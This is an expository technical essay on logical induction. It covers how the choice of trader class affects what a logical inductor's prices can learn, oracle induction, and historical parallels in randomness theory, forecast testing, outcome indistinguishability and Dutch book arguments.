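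The list for polynomial time avoids this. The corresponding U has to run the nth program for as long as the nth polynomial allows, and the list contains polynomials of every degree, so no single polynomial bounds U's running time and U is outside the class. Listing all programs without time limits and ignoring those that never finish wouldn't work, because MarketMaker needs today's orders to set today's prices and has no general way to determine whether a program will finish. Stopping each program after some computable number of steps would impose a time limit again.

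A program can list many classes of trader that lie between the exponential-time traders and the class of all computable traders, which can't be listed. For example, it can list the traders whose programs PA proves will finish every day, by searching through all the proofs of PA. If what PA proves about these programs is true, the trader U for that list also finishes every day, but PA can't prove that it does. Adding U gives a slightly larger class that can also be listed, and the same argument applies to it. There is therefore no largest class for which the construction gives a computable market.

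A market with a halting oracle could avoid exploitation by every computable trader. On day n, it would use the oracle to find which of the first n programs halt, and run only those. The argument about χₙ shows that the market needs some uncomputable resource of this kind, because a trader could run the program of any computable market to find its prices.

### Five classes compared

The table compares the classes using the digits of pi, with every class on the original schedule. It assumes that traders cannot distinguish the digits they are unable to compute from random ones.

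| Class of traders | What the prices get right by day n | What the prices miss | What the market costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Only the errors that these particular traders bet on | Convergence and coherence, which need a trader for every sentence and every size of error | Sometimes almost nothing: a constant price of 50 cents defeats a trader that orders 0.5 − P shares |
| At most c·n² steps, for any constant c | The digit at position n | The digit at position n³, priced at about 0.1 | Less than for polynomial time, but more than about n steps |
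| Polynomial time | The digits at positions n and n³ | The digit at position 2ⁿ, priced at about 0.1 | More than any polynomial |
| Exponential time | The digit at position 2ⁿ as well | The digit at the position given by the Ackermann function, priced at about 0.1 | More than 2^(n^c) for every c |
| All computable traders | The digit at any position that a program can calculate from n | No computable sequence of provable or refutable sentences | No program can compute the prices |

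Quadratic-time traders would be enough to secure coherence and convergence, because the traders that enforce those properties run within that limit. Timely learning, which means pricing theorems correctly by day n, would be weaker. To establish it, the paper uses a trader that writes out its earlier bets again each day. With n² steps for up to n bets, this trader has about n steps for each, which is enough only for sentences that are quick to produce.

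It is not known how much faster an inductor for this class could be. The running time of the published algorithm is not well defined until someone fixes the order in which it lists traders and rational prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a tradeoff between how long an inductor spends on each day's prices and how quickly those prices approach their limits, and they suggest measuring it as a research problem. The table gives lower bounds for the polynomial and exponential rows, but the construction is not known to give similarly tight upper bounds.

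Exponential-time traders are impractical to run even on early days. A trader that uses 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.27 × 10³⁰ of them on day 100, and a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would take some 40,000 years to run it for that day. A trader that uses n³ steps needs a million. Skipping days, as in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, slows the schedule but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

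With computable traders, at the bottom of the table, the problem that logical induction was supposed to solve disappears. Suppose that every φₙ in some computable sequence is either provable or refutable. On day n, a computable trader can search for a proof of φₙ or of its negation until it finds one, then bet on φₙ knowing its truth value. A market that withstands such traders must price every sentence in the sequence close to 0 or 1 in a timely manner, so it doesn't need the frequencies that a limited reasoner falls back on. In the long run, it remains uncertain only about sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes.

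It also loses most of its knowledge of itself. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns accurate beliefs about its own current prices. Their theorems rely on the market being a program, because PA can then settle every sentence about what the market does on a given day. If no program computes the prices, PA is not guaranteed to settle these sentences.

### Traders that read the theorems

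A class can restrict a trader's inputs as well as its running time. In the original definition, a trader's program receives only the day number. It can still use the theorems by running the deductive process itself, because that process is computable. If the process also reported coin tosses or measurements of the physical world, no program could reproduce its output, and a trader could not find out which of its bets had been settled.

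This obstacle disappears if each trader receives everything the deductive process has revealed up to day n − 1 before producing its strategy for day n. The definition of exploitation stays essentially the same, and so does the algorithm, except that the market now needs the same data as its traders.

Suppose a sensor produces one bit a day. We can add a symbol S to the language, so that S(n) means "the nth bit is a 1", and have the deductive process reveal S(n) or its negation on day n. A trader can then look for patterns in the past bits and bet on future ones. If the sensor records tosses of a fair coin, the price of S(n) for the next toss should settle near 0.5, by the same reasoning that gives a price of 0.1 to each possible value of a digit of pi that no trader can calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a similar application in which some sentences describe bits of a webcam image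 and others are mathematical, so that one market learns about both.

The change requires a new definition of "efficiently computable". One natural definition allows time polynomial in n plus the total length of the sentences revealed so far, so that traders have time to read what they receive. But then the deductive process sets the traders' time limit. On day n, the standard process reveals all theorems with proofs of up to n characters, and their number grows exponentially with n, since every short sentence φ contributes "if φ then φ" and many others. A trader whose running time is polynomial in the length of that list can take exponentially many steps in n. The class would therefore contain exponential-time traders on the original schedule, and the market would need the resources listed in the table's fourth row. It is safer to give the traders only the sensor's bits, since each trader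 can compute the theorems from those within an ordinary polynomial limit.

### An oracle that traders and market share

The argument about χₙ shows that a market must be slower than its traders. *Oracle induction* is an attempt to make the two more equal by giving both access to the same bounded reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers questions of the form "does program A output 1 with a probability greater than p?" Program A may toss coins, must run within a time limit, and may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

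The oracle's freedom to answer randomly in this case prevents paradoxes. A program might ask the oracle whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is then allowed to answer randomly.

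In oracle induction, the market's prices on day t form a probability distribution over strings of bits, each representing a world. To produce a string, the market picks a trader's program at random, with shorter programs more likely, and a budget b with probability about 2^(−b). The trader names a condition, such as "the third bit is a 1", and the market returns a string drawn from its own distribution among those that satisfy the condition. If the trader takes too long or might have exceeded its budget, no condition applies and the market draws from its whole distribution. The distribution is therefore defined in terms of itself, and the oracle makes this circular definition consistent. With probability 2^(−(t+3)), the market instead picks a string uniformly at random, so that every string has some chance.

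Each trader stakes one dollar a day, spread over the worlds in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. If the market assigns probability P to the true world and the trader assigns it T, the trader gets back T/P dollars. This is equivalent to the old system. For example, when the market gives a condition probability 0.25, a trader that names the condition gets back 4 dollars if it is true and nothing if it is false, the same as from buying four shares at 25 cents.

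*Oracle Induction Proofs* proves that no trader within the time limit exploits this market, following the steps of the original construction. If a trader exploits the market, so does a copy of it with a budget, and therefore so does a weighted combination of all the budgeted copies. But that combination can't exploit the market. A trader may also query the oracle about today's prices. If it tries the trick with χₙ and queries whether the price is above 50 cents, the answer is random when the price is exactly 50 cents, so it doesn't help.

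The oracle still has to do the hard computation. To decide whether some assignment makes a formula with n variables true, a problem called satisfiability, the market queries the oracle on whether a random string of n bits satisfies the formula with probability above 2^(−(n+1)). A single satisfying string already has probability 2^(−n), so the answer is always right. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for satisfiability, and the market relies on such answers constantly. The oracle must also handle longer computations than the traders may perform. If traders have f steps on day t and the market considers the first l bits, the oracle has to cover programs that run for about l³ + t³l² + lf + f·log f steps. With f and l both equal to t², this is about t⁷ steps.

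Some theorems about logical inductors carry over to oracle inductors, but for others this is unclear. A trader that stakes only a dollar a day can imitate an ordinary trader if the ordinary one never risks more than a dollar in a day and its formulas can be both written down and evaluated in polynomial time. Nearly all the traders in the proofs of "Logical Induction" meet both conditions. The exceptions are the traders used to prove two theorems, one on conditioning a market on further axioms and one on the lack of bias when answers arrive in time. If suitable replacements exist, as the proposal conjectures, then oracle inductors have all the desirable properties of ordinary ones. They also have an advantage over ordinary inductors. Each day's prices come from a single probability distribution, so they obey the laws of probability from the start, whereas an ordinary inductor's prices need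 only do so in the limit.

Still, the two standards probably don't coincide, because an oracle trader can toss coins to spread its stake over more conditions than a polynomial-time trader could write down. A second conjecture is therefore that some polynomial-time trader of each kind exploits some market that satisfies the other standard. The betting game also has the drawback that it rewards traders for moving the market in the right direction rather than for stating what they believe, so one can't read a trader's stakes as its probabilities.

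### Inductors of different strength side by side

Two markets can both satisfy the original criterion and still differ greatly in strength, because a market may withstand more traders than the criterion requires. As a result, the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample that uses two inductors "of distinctly different strengths".

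The sentences χₙ show how this can happen. Let χₙ refer to the prices of the weaker market, and suppose the stronger market withstands a class of traders that can compute those prices. The weaker market prices χₙ near 50 cents, while the stronger one prices it near a dollar if it is true and near zero if it is false. The average of the two prices is therefore near 75 cents for true sentences and near 25 cents for false ones. A simple trader can buy when the average is high and sell when it is low, switching smoothly around 50 cents, and gain about 25 cents each time. If it waits for each bet to settle before making the next, it exploits the average. It doesn't need to compute anything difficult, because the average price already reflects what the stronger market knows.

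Differences in strength also matter when one reasoner tries to predict another. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose repeatedly between a reward of 5 and a reward of 10. The agent gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the 5. To gather evidence about both choices, it occasionally picks one at random.

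Suppose first that the predictor is exactly as strong as the agent and has the same beliefs. The agent can then look up the prediction, which is the same whether the agent is about to take the 5 or the 10, because neither can foresee a random choice. Taking the 10 therefore pays more in every round. The agent learns to take it almost always, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent misses the large reward.

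A predictor with a much stronger inductor can foresee even the agent's random choices, which look random only to weaker reasoners. When the agent tries the 5, the predictor has expected it and the agent gets the large reward, so its evidence now favours the choice with the highest reward. The same agent with the same rewards can therefore learn opposite behaviour depending on whether its class of traders matches the predictor's.

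One inductor can be ahead of another by receiving data earlier, as well as by having more computing power. A second version of the problem adds a random bit each day. The agent's inductor receives the bit promptly, and its traders may read it directly, so this set-up needs traders with access to data that no program can calculate. The predictor has the stronger inductor but receives the bits much later. It can predict exactly what the agent would do for either value of the bit. Until the bit arrives, it gives each value a probability of one half. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided that the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0.

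The agent would do best to take the 10 when the bit is 1 and the 5 when the bit is 0. But when the bit is 1, it can't affect what it would have done had the bit been 0, and when the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its reward. So it learns to take the 10 in both cases and never gets the large reward. A larger class of traders would not help, because the agent already has all the relevant facts when it chooses.

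## The view that dependence on a class cannot be avoided

For any class of traders, some sequence of sentences looks random to that class but is easy for a larger class to predict. One can take this as a fault in the logical induction criterion, or hold that it should be expected because "unpredictable" and "well predicted" mean something only relative to a set of tests. *Predictions as statements and decisions* says of forecasts in general that whoever issues them should agree in advance on how to test them, and that this agreement gives them their empirical meaning. Most of the case for the second view comes from the theory of random sequences and the testing of forecasters, two subjects in which people looked for a standard that didn't depend on a choice of tests.

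### Rules for selecting tosses

In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed two conditions for an infinite sequence of coin tosses to be random. The proportion of heads must tend to a limit, and it must tend to the same limit in every infinite subsequence that a *selection rule* picks out. A selection rule decides whether to include each toss by looking only at the tosses before it. *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009) illustrates the second condition with the sequence 101010…. Half of its terms are 1s, but a rule that takes the first, third and fifth terms and so on selects only 1s, so a gambler who bet only on those tosses would always win. Von Mises understood the second condition as the principle that no gambling system beats the odds.

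The difficulty was to say which rules count. If every mathematical function from past tosses to "include" or "skip" is a rule, then almost no sequence passes, because for any given sequence some function includes exactly the 1s, even though nobody could write that function down without already knowing the sequence.

Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper made proposals that amount to allowing only rules that look for a fixed pattern in the last few tosses. This class of rules is too small. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) gives the sequence 011011100101…. Every pattern of r bits appears in it with frequency 2⁻ʳ in the long run, so no such rule selects tosses with a different proportion of 1s. Yet anyone who can count in binary can predict every bit. Von Mises rejected the proposals because he did not think a predictable sequence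 could be random.

Abraham Wald heard Popper present his version at a Vienna seminar in February 1935 and answered with one of his own. A formal system has only countably many formulas, so it can define only countably many selection rules. In a 1937 paper, Wald proved that for any countable set of rules there are sequences that meet von Mises's conditions for every rule in the set. He did not try to say which set was right, so "random" in his sense means random relative to a stated family of rules. According to *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019), von Mises saw no canonical choice of rules, and *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014) describes him as completely satisfied with Wald's result.

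Alonzo Church tried to remove the relativity in 1940 by using every rule that a program can compute. *Some thoughts upon axiomatized languages with estension tools* calls the result an "absolute notion of collective", where "collective" is von Mises's word for a random sequence.

### From selecting to betting

By then Jean Ville had found a weakness that no choice of selection rules could repair. In 1939 he proved that for any countable set of rules, there is a sequence that passes all of them even though, at every point in the sequence, at least half of the tosses so far are 1s. With a fair coin, the lead would pass back and forth between 0s and 1s forever.

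Ville replaced selection rules with betting strategies. A *martingale* is a function d that gives a gambler's capital, never negative, after each finite string of outcomes σ. Bets on a fair coin pay even money, so

d(σ) = ½·d(σ0) + ½·d(σ1),

where σ0 and σ1 are σ followed by a 0 and by a 1. A gambler with 10 dollars who stakes 4 of them on a 1 will have 14 or 6, and the average is 10. The martingale succeeds on an infinite sequence if the capital has no upper bound along it. A sequence is random relative to a class of martingales if none of them succeeds. This is very close to the definition of exploitation.

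A simple martingale succeeds on Ville's sequence, provided that the sequence passes the computable selection rules. The gambler starts with one dollar and stakes a dollar on 1 at every toss, so the capital is always one dollar plus the lead of the 1s. The 1s never fall behind, so the gambler never goes broke. The lead must also grow without limit. If it kept returning to some value and eventually never fell below it, a 1 would have to follow each return, and a rule could select those tosses, all but finitely many of which would be 1s. The sequence can pass the selection rules and still allow this profit because the rules constrain only the proportion of 1s. A lead of 1,000 after a million tosses earns the gambler 1,000 dollars, but the proportion of 1s is 0.5005.

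The sequence of binary numbers shows that the class matters for martingales too. Suppose a gambler chooses which side to bet on, and what share of capital to stake, by looking only at the last three tosses. In the long run this gambler wins and loses equally often after each pattern. If the share is one half, a win and a loss multiply the capital by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so it shrinks toward zero. The same holds for any fixed number of past tosses, so the sequence is random relative to the class of gamblers who look back a fixed number of tosses. A gambler who can count in binary knows each bit in advance, and by staking everything each time turns one dollar into 1,048,576 dollars in 20 tosses.

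Such a sequence can be built against any class of computable martingales that a program can list. The kth gambler starts with one dollar, has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, and joins at toss k. Before each toss, the construction computes what the weighted total would be after a 0 and after a 1. The current total is the average of these two values, so at least one of them is no higher than the current total, and that outcome becomes the next bit. The weighted total therefore never exceeds one dollar, and the kth gambler never has more than 2ᵏ dollars. But anyone with the time to run the construction can compute every bit in advance. MarketMaker works in much the same way, except that it chooses prices instead of outcomes.

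The traders in logical induction are gamblers in Ville's sense, because they choose freely how much to bet and on which side. Von Mises's condition reappears in the theorem that a logical inductor prices pseudorandom sentences at the frequency with which they are true, since "pseudorandom" is defined relative to the selections that the traders can make.

### Martin-Löf's largest test and Schnorr's objection

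Per Martin-Löf proposed the best candidate for an absolute definition of randomness in 1966. In his definition, a test is a program that lists, for each k, intervals with total probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. A sequence fails the test if the intervals cover it for every k, which happens with probability zero, and a sequence is random if it passes every such test. One of these tests is at least as strong as all the others together, so there seems to be no need to choose a class of tests.

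Martin-Löf's tests, though, correspond to betting strategies whose capital a program can only approximate from below. The program finds more of the capital as it runs but can never determine how much remains. This is also why the strongest test exists. An unfinished computation counts as capital not yet found, so a program can list all the strategies and pool them. The diagonal trader U showed that this is impossible for the computable traders, because some programs never finish.

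Claus-Peter Schnorr objected to Martin-Löf's definition around 1970, because a gambler who can't compute the capital can't compute the stake either, and so can't place the bet. Schnorr thought that an effective test should be one that somebody could carry out, and he worked with computable martingales. His definition counts more sequences as random, and no single computable martingale succeeds on every sequence where some other one does. In 2013 Samuel Buss and Mia Minnes weakened the objection by characterising Martin-Löf's random sequences through computable betting strategies that may toss coins. People who agree on what a computer can do may therefore still disagree about which tests to admit. A logical inductor's limiting prices dominate the universal semimeasure, which Martin-Löf's approach admits but Schnorr's doesn't, because it can't be computed.

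In the early 1990s, Jack Lutz extended the definitions to limited computing time by using martingales computable in polynomial time, and Klaus Ambos-Spies and Elvira Mayordomo later surveyed the resulting theory. Time is measured as a function of the number of tosses so far, which corresponds to the day number in logical induction. No program can compute a polynomial-time random sequence in polynomial time, since a gambler could run that program and bet on its output. But if the list in the construction above introduces larger polynomials slowly enough, the nth bit of such a sequence can be computed in about n^(log n) steps. A gambler with slightly more time than the class allows can therefore predict the whole sequence.

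### What makes a class look natural

Stephen Kleene, Church and Alan Turing defined "computable" in quite different ways, but their definitions pick out the same functions, so Church's class doesn't depend on the kind of machine. The class also has the closure properties that the theory needs. For example, *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) notes that one computable rule applied after another is again a computable rule, so any infinite sequence that such a rule selects from a random sequence is itself random. It adds that Church could have used computable martingales just as easily and probably didn't realise their importance. Machine-independence was a reason to allow all computable rules, but it couldn't show that selection rules were the wrong kind of test.

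Polynomial time has weaker versions of the same virtues. Ordinary deterministic machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so the polynomial-time class is the same for all of them. A class with a limit of c·n steps depends on the machine. For example, checking whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards requires about n steps on a Turing machine with two tapes and about n² on one with a single tape.

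This stability rules out some classes but leaves more than one. Exponential time also stays the same whichever of these machines is used, and so does the intermediate class with limits of the form n^((log n)^c). The agreement also depends on which machines count as reasonable. A quantum computer could factor n-digit numbers in polynomial time, and nobody knows how to do that on an ordinary computer. Polynomial time is the smallest class that includes linear time and is closed under squaring the time limit. That is a good reason to choose it for someone who wants convenient theorems with as little computing time as possible, but no theorem shows that it is the right bound for a reasoner.

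So the history supports the claim that some class is unavoidable, but it gives less support to the claim that all classes are equally arbitrary. People had reasons to reject the class that uses only recent tosses, and to leave selection rules for martingales. In both cases somebody produced a sequence that counted as random under the class but clearly was not.

### Tests that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything

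In forecasting, one person produces probabilities and another judges them. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed a test called *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on about 30 per cent of the days on which they gave a probability of rain close to 30 per cent, and likewise for every other value.

Plain calibration is easy to satisfy. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent passes. So in 1985 Dawid required calibration on every subsequence of days that a computable rule selects, which applies Church's class to forecasts. He showed that if two computable forecasters both pass on the same weather, their forecasts must agree in the long run. If one forecaster's probability exceeded the other's by more than 0.1 on infinitely many days, a program could select exactly those days. Each forecaster's average forecast on those days would have to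 match the frequency of rain, which is impossible because the two averages would differ by more than 0.1.

This argument comes as close as any here to establishing probabilities that don't depend on who assigns them, but it works only if the tests can compute both forecasts. Logical inductors don't meet that condition, because computing a market's prices must take longer than its traders are allowed to run, and two inductors of different strength can disagree forever about the weaker one's own prices. Dawid's standard can also be impossible to meet. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half, no definite forecast is calibrated, because it always rains on the days with forecasts below one half and never on the others.

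A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing each forecast at random, provided that the weather can't depend on the outcome of the draw. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra used this to construct a method that is almost certain to be calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days. The method requires no knowledge of the weather, and *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) calls its user a "charlatan". In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni generalised the result to every test that gives its verdict after finitely many days and almost always passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For each such test, some randomised method passes with high probability whatever happens, so the test can't reliably distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who knows nothing.

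Sandroni put no limit on how much the imitator computes. Fortnow and Vohra add a time limit in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2006, published in *Econometrica* in 2009). They prove that for every time limit t(n) there is a good test that takes only a polynomial factor longer, and a sequence of outcomes on which every forecaster within the limit eventually fails the test.

For a single forecaster who doesn't randomise, the construction computes the forecast at each step and chooses as the next outcome one to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most one half. After seven days, the forecaster has given the resulting sequence, s*, a probability of at most (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. The test fails a forecaster only if s* occurs and the forecaster gave it less than 1 per cent. Someone who states the true probabilities therefore has a less than 1 per cent chance of failing.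 To defeat all forecasters within the time limit, Fortnow and Vohra take them in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that each comes up repeatedly.

As in the argument about χₙ, the winner is the side that can run the other's program. Fortnow and Vohra's next result relies instead on a test that takes far less computation than any known way of passing it. The test treats the sequence of outcomes as the digits of a number m followed by a list of its prime factors, for example 91, 13, 7, and quickly checks whether the list is correct. If it is, the test fails any forecaster who gave the rest of the sequence a probability below some ε after seeing 91. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities rarely fails. But a forecaster who passes on every possible sequence must give a probability of at least ε to the correct factors of every m. Drawing continuations at random from those forecasts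 then produces the factors after about 1/ε attempts, or 100 attempts if ε is 1 per cent.

With some padding of the sequence, this test runs in linear time. A second linear-time test treats the outcomes as a conversation in which a powerful prover convinces a checker of some claim. A forecaster who always passes it can solve every problem solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. So the imitation without knowledge in Sandroni's theorem requires enormous computing power. A claim that someone forecasts well has to specify the tests, and whether passing them is evidence of knowledge depends on how limited the forecaster's computing power is.

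### Outcome indistinguishability

The newest version of the view makes the class part of the definition. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), consider a predictor that assigns probabilities to individuals, for example the probability that a patient will recover. Let p*(x) be the true probability for individual x and p(x) the predicted one. A *distinguisher* is a program that sees an individual and an outcome and answers 0 or 1. The outcome comes either from nature, with probability p*(x), or from a simulated coin toss, with probability p(x). The predictor passes relative to a class of distinguishers if, for every one in the class,

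|Pr[answer 1 on nature's outcomes] − Pr[answer 1 on simulated outcomes]| ≤ ε.

The predictor only has to produce a world that no member of the class can distinguish from the real one, so p need not be close to p*.

The definition comes in four strengths, according to what the distinguishers may know about the predictor.

| Level | What the distinguisher gets |
|---|---|
| No access | The individual and the outcome |
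| Sample access | Also the prediction p(x) for that individual |
| Oracle access | Also the predictions for other individuals it asks about |
| Code access | The full description of the predictor |

The difference between the first two is already large. Suppose that half of all patients recover with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, that no distinguisher in the class can tell the groups apart, and that the predictor assigns 0.2 to the first group and 0.8 to the second. Without access, no distinguisher in the class can detect the error, because half of the patients recover in both the real and the simulated data. With sample access, a distinguisher can answer 1 whenever the prediction is 0.8 and the patient recovers, which happens for 10 per cent of real patients and 40 per cent of simulated ones.

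A trader in logical induction has something like sample access, because its order can depend on today's price, though only continuously. It also has code access, because the market is a program that the trader can run, as in the argument about χₙ.

### Supersimulators

At the highest level the distinguishers can be larger than the predictor, since they must at least have time to read its description. Dwork and colleagues had already proved that predictors could pass at this level. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, worked out what this meant for computational complexity, and the result seems to contradict the earlier claims that a predictor needs more computation than the tests it must pass.

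A program's size here is its circuit size, the number of logic gates it needs to handle inputs of n bits. Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a regularity lemma, which states that for any function g, however complex, a circuit of size about s/ε² can imitate g well enough to pass every test of size s, up to an error of ε. The imitator is larger than the tests, and it provably has to be. For any size s′, some function computable with roughly n·s′ gates correlates only weakly with every circuit of size s′, so a test that computes this function will detect any imitator of size s′.

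Dwork and Tankala avoid these proofs by changing the order of the choices. In the counterexample, someone fixes the size of the imitator and then picks a function to defeat it. In their theorem, the function g comes first, and the size s depends on it. For every g, every exponent k and every tolerance ε, there is an imitator of size s that passes all tests of size up to sᵏ. With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, s lies between n and n^(10³⁰⁰), whatever g is.

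The proof starts with the prediction ½ for every input. If some test of the permitted size distinguishes the predictions from reality with an advantage of more than ε, the proof moves each prediction by at most ε in the direction the test indicates, and raises the permitted size to match the new, larger predictor. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least ¾ε². The error starts at no more than ¼, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, which is 33 for ε = 0.1. After at most that many corrections, no test of the permitted size has an advantage of more than ε, and the current predictor is the one required.

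For any given function, then, there is a scale at which tests can grow to the hundredth power of their current size and find almost nothing more. If circuits of size n¹⁰⁰ can do hardly better than guessing at g, the constant prediction ½ already passes. If there is a shortcut that takes n⁵⁰ gates, the predictor may need to incorporate it before it passes. Dwork and Tankala mention a related result, that training a neural network to minimise squared error makes it pass tests of this general kind at every network size except for a bounded number of "unlucky" ones. The choice of class seems less arbitrary if it makes a difference at only a few scales. But nobody can say beforehand which scales those are, and the upper limit of n^(10³⁰⁰) is of no practical use.

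In a follow-up, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025, revised April 2026), Dwork and Tankala study which properties of an unknown function a small circuit can test from m random examples. They prove that any such property is nearly the same as one that depends only on the function's average value on each part of some partition of the inputs. A circuit larger than the tester by a factor of at most 2^(O(m)) can compute which part an input belongs to. A limited tester can therefore detect only frequencies on recognisable selections, which connects the result with von Mises. The proof needs an imitator that tests slightly larger than itself can't distinguish from the original, and the ordinary regularity lemma can't supply one.

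A market can't use the same method, mainly because of what it has to predict. A supersimulator has to imitate one function, which is fixed in advance. Suppose that function, g, was defined to contradict a particular predictor h, with g(x) = 1 exactly when h(x) is below one half. A test slightly larger than h can compute h(x) and detect its errors. But a circuit slightly larger than h can also compute g, so one can switch to a larger predictor, which g was not defined to contradict. Switching to a larger market doesn't help a logical inductor in this way. Its language contains sentences about every program, so for each market, however large, there is already a sequence χₙ about that market's own prices, and the criterion requires good prices on all such sequences at once.

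The standard of success is also more lenient for a supersimulator, which may leave every test an advantage of ε on average over all inputs and so can be badly wrong on a small fraction of them. But a trader that could count on gaining 10 cents from each settled bet would exploit the market, however rare the sentences it bet on. Dwork and Tankala's theorem also provides a separate circuit for each input length n, with no fast method for finding it, whereas a market must be a single program that sets the prices every day.

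## The case for inexploitability as the standard for limited reasoners

Even if any standard for probabilities needs some class of tests, using bets as the tests needs its own justification. That justification goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" and to Bruno de Finetti, who developed the idea in 1937. They argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because anyone whose beliefs break those laws is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The logical induction criterion weakens this standard and inherits some of the old objections to it.

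### Beliefs that lose money whatever happens

Suppose someone thinks rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely and no rain is 50 per cent likely, and will buy or sell bets that pay one dollar at the matching prices of 60 and 50 cents. A bookmaker sells her both bets for $1.10. Exactly one of them pays, so she gets a dollar back and loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

A similar method works against other violations. Say she prices "the die will show 1" at 30 cents, "it will show 2" at 30 cents, and "it will show 1 or 2" at 50 cents. The bookmaker sells her the first two bets for 60 cents and buys the third from her for 50. If the die shows 1 or 2, she collects a dollar on one of the first two bets and pays a dollar on the third. Otherwise no bet pays. In both cases the bookmaker keeps the 10-cent difference.

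The Dutch book theorem states that if prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss for whoever set them. In 1955 Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices which obey the laws allow no such set, provided the bookmaker is limited to finitely many bets. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the case for obeying the laws needs the converse too. If prices that obey the laws also allowed a sure loss, the threat of one would be no reason to obey the laws.

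The argument also needs the non-mathematical premises that people's degrees of belief match the prices at which they would bet, and that anyone open to a sure loss is irrational. Most of the objections concern these premises.

### Losing to someone who knows a proof

Let φ again be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", suppose that φ is true, and let a reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit price it at 10 cents. Anyone who has calculated it can buy a share from her and collect a dollar. Arithmetic settles the digit, so she is as certain to lose 90 cents as she was to lose on the two bets about rain. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't to guarantee a profit. To be safe from every bookmaker, she would have to price every theorem at a dollar.

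Weakening the requirement to certainty about tautologies, the sentences that are true by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that people who met this requirement could still lose for certain by betting against "if b has F, then something has F", which is a logical truth but not a tautology. Even tautologies are hard to recognise. A reader's comment under the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* describes n bets on n clauses of the form "p and not-q and r", each costing 1 dollar and paying n + 1 dollars if its clause is true. Buying them all costs n dollars and returns at least n + 1 if any clause is true. The profit is certain exactly when every combination of truth values makes some clause true, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for checking that.

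The classic argument can even favour a blind guess over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a person must post a price for a sentence she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she has no idea which. If she posts 50 cents, a bettor who knows the answer is certain to take 50 cents from her. If she posts zero or a dollar, she may be right and lose nothing. The encyclopedia article points out that 50 cents nevertheless describes her evidence better.

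### Good, Hacking and the worlds a person has ruled out

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good described probability as "the logic (rather than the psychology) of degrees of belief". Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to him. They also credit him with proposing a weaker form of coherence (agreement with the laws of probability) that limited reasoners could meet, and a requirement that any method of assigning probabilities to logical claims be computable.

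*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) reconstructs an idea that Ian Hacking proposed in 1967. A set of bets is irrational if the person would be better off refusing it "whatever happens", meaning in every world under consideration, so we have to say which worlds to consider. If we consider only the actual world, every losing bet is irrational, which is absurd. If we consider only the logically possible worlds, people have to know all of logic. Hacking considers the *personally possible* worlds, which are those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or anything else.

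Pettigrew's example is a first-year logic student who meets Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), and hasn't yet finished its four-row truth table. The law is a tautology, so if she sells a $1 bet on it for 70 cents, the buyer is certain to win 30 cents. But she hasn't yet excluded a world where the formula is false and the buyer loses 70 cents, so the sale doesn't show that she is irrational. It would if she had completed the table. In Pettigrew's view, a rational person does as well as she can with limited resources, judged from her own limited point of view, but an ideal agent, with no limits on computation or memory, must know all of logic.

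*Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments*, a forum post, applies a similar idea to a program that searches for contradictions. The price of "φ or ψ" must equal the sum of the prices of φ and ψ only after the search has found that they contradict each other. This rule is very weak. A reasoner could price a million unproved theorems of the same simple form at one cent each, see them proved one by one, and still price the next at one cent without ever violating a constraint she knew about.

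### What the criterion changes in the old argument

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of "Logical Induction", defines exploitation in one sentence. The definition differs from the Dutch book argument in the size of the gain, the choice of bettors and the choice of worlds.

| | Dutch book argument | Logical induction criterion |
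|---|---|---|
| What the bettor must be able to win | Any sum, for certain | Unlimited sums at limited risk |
| Who may bet | Anybody, whatever they know | Traders that work out each day's order in polynomial time |
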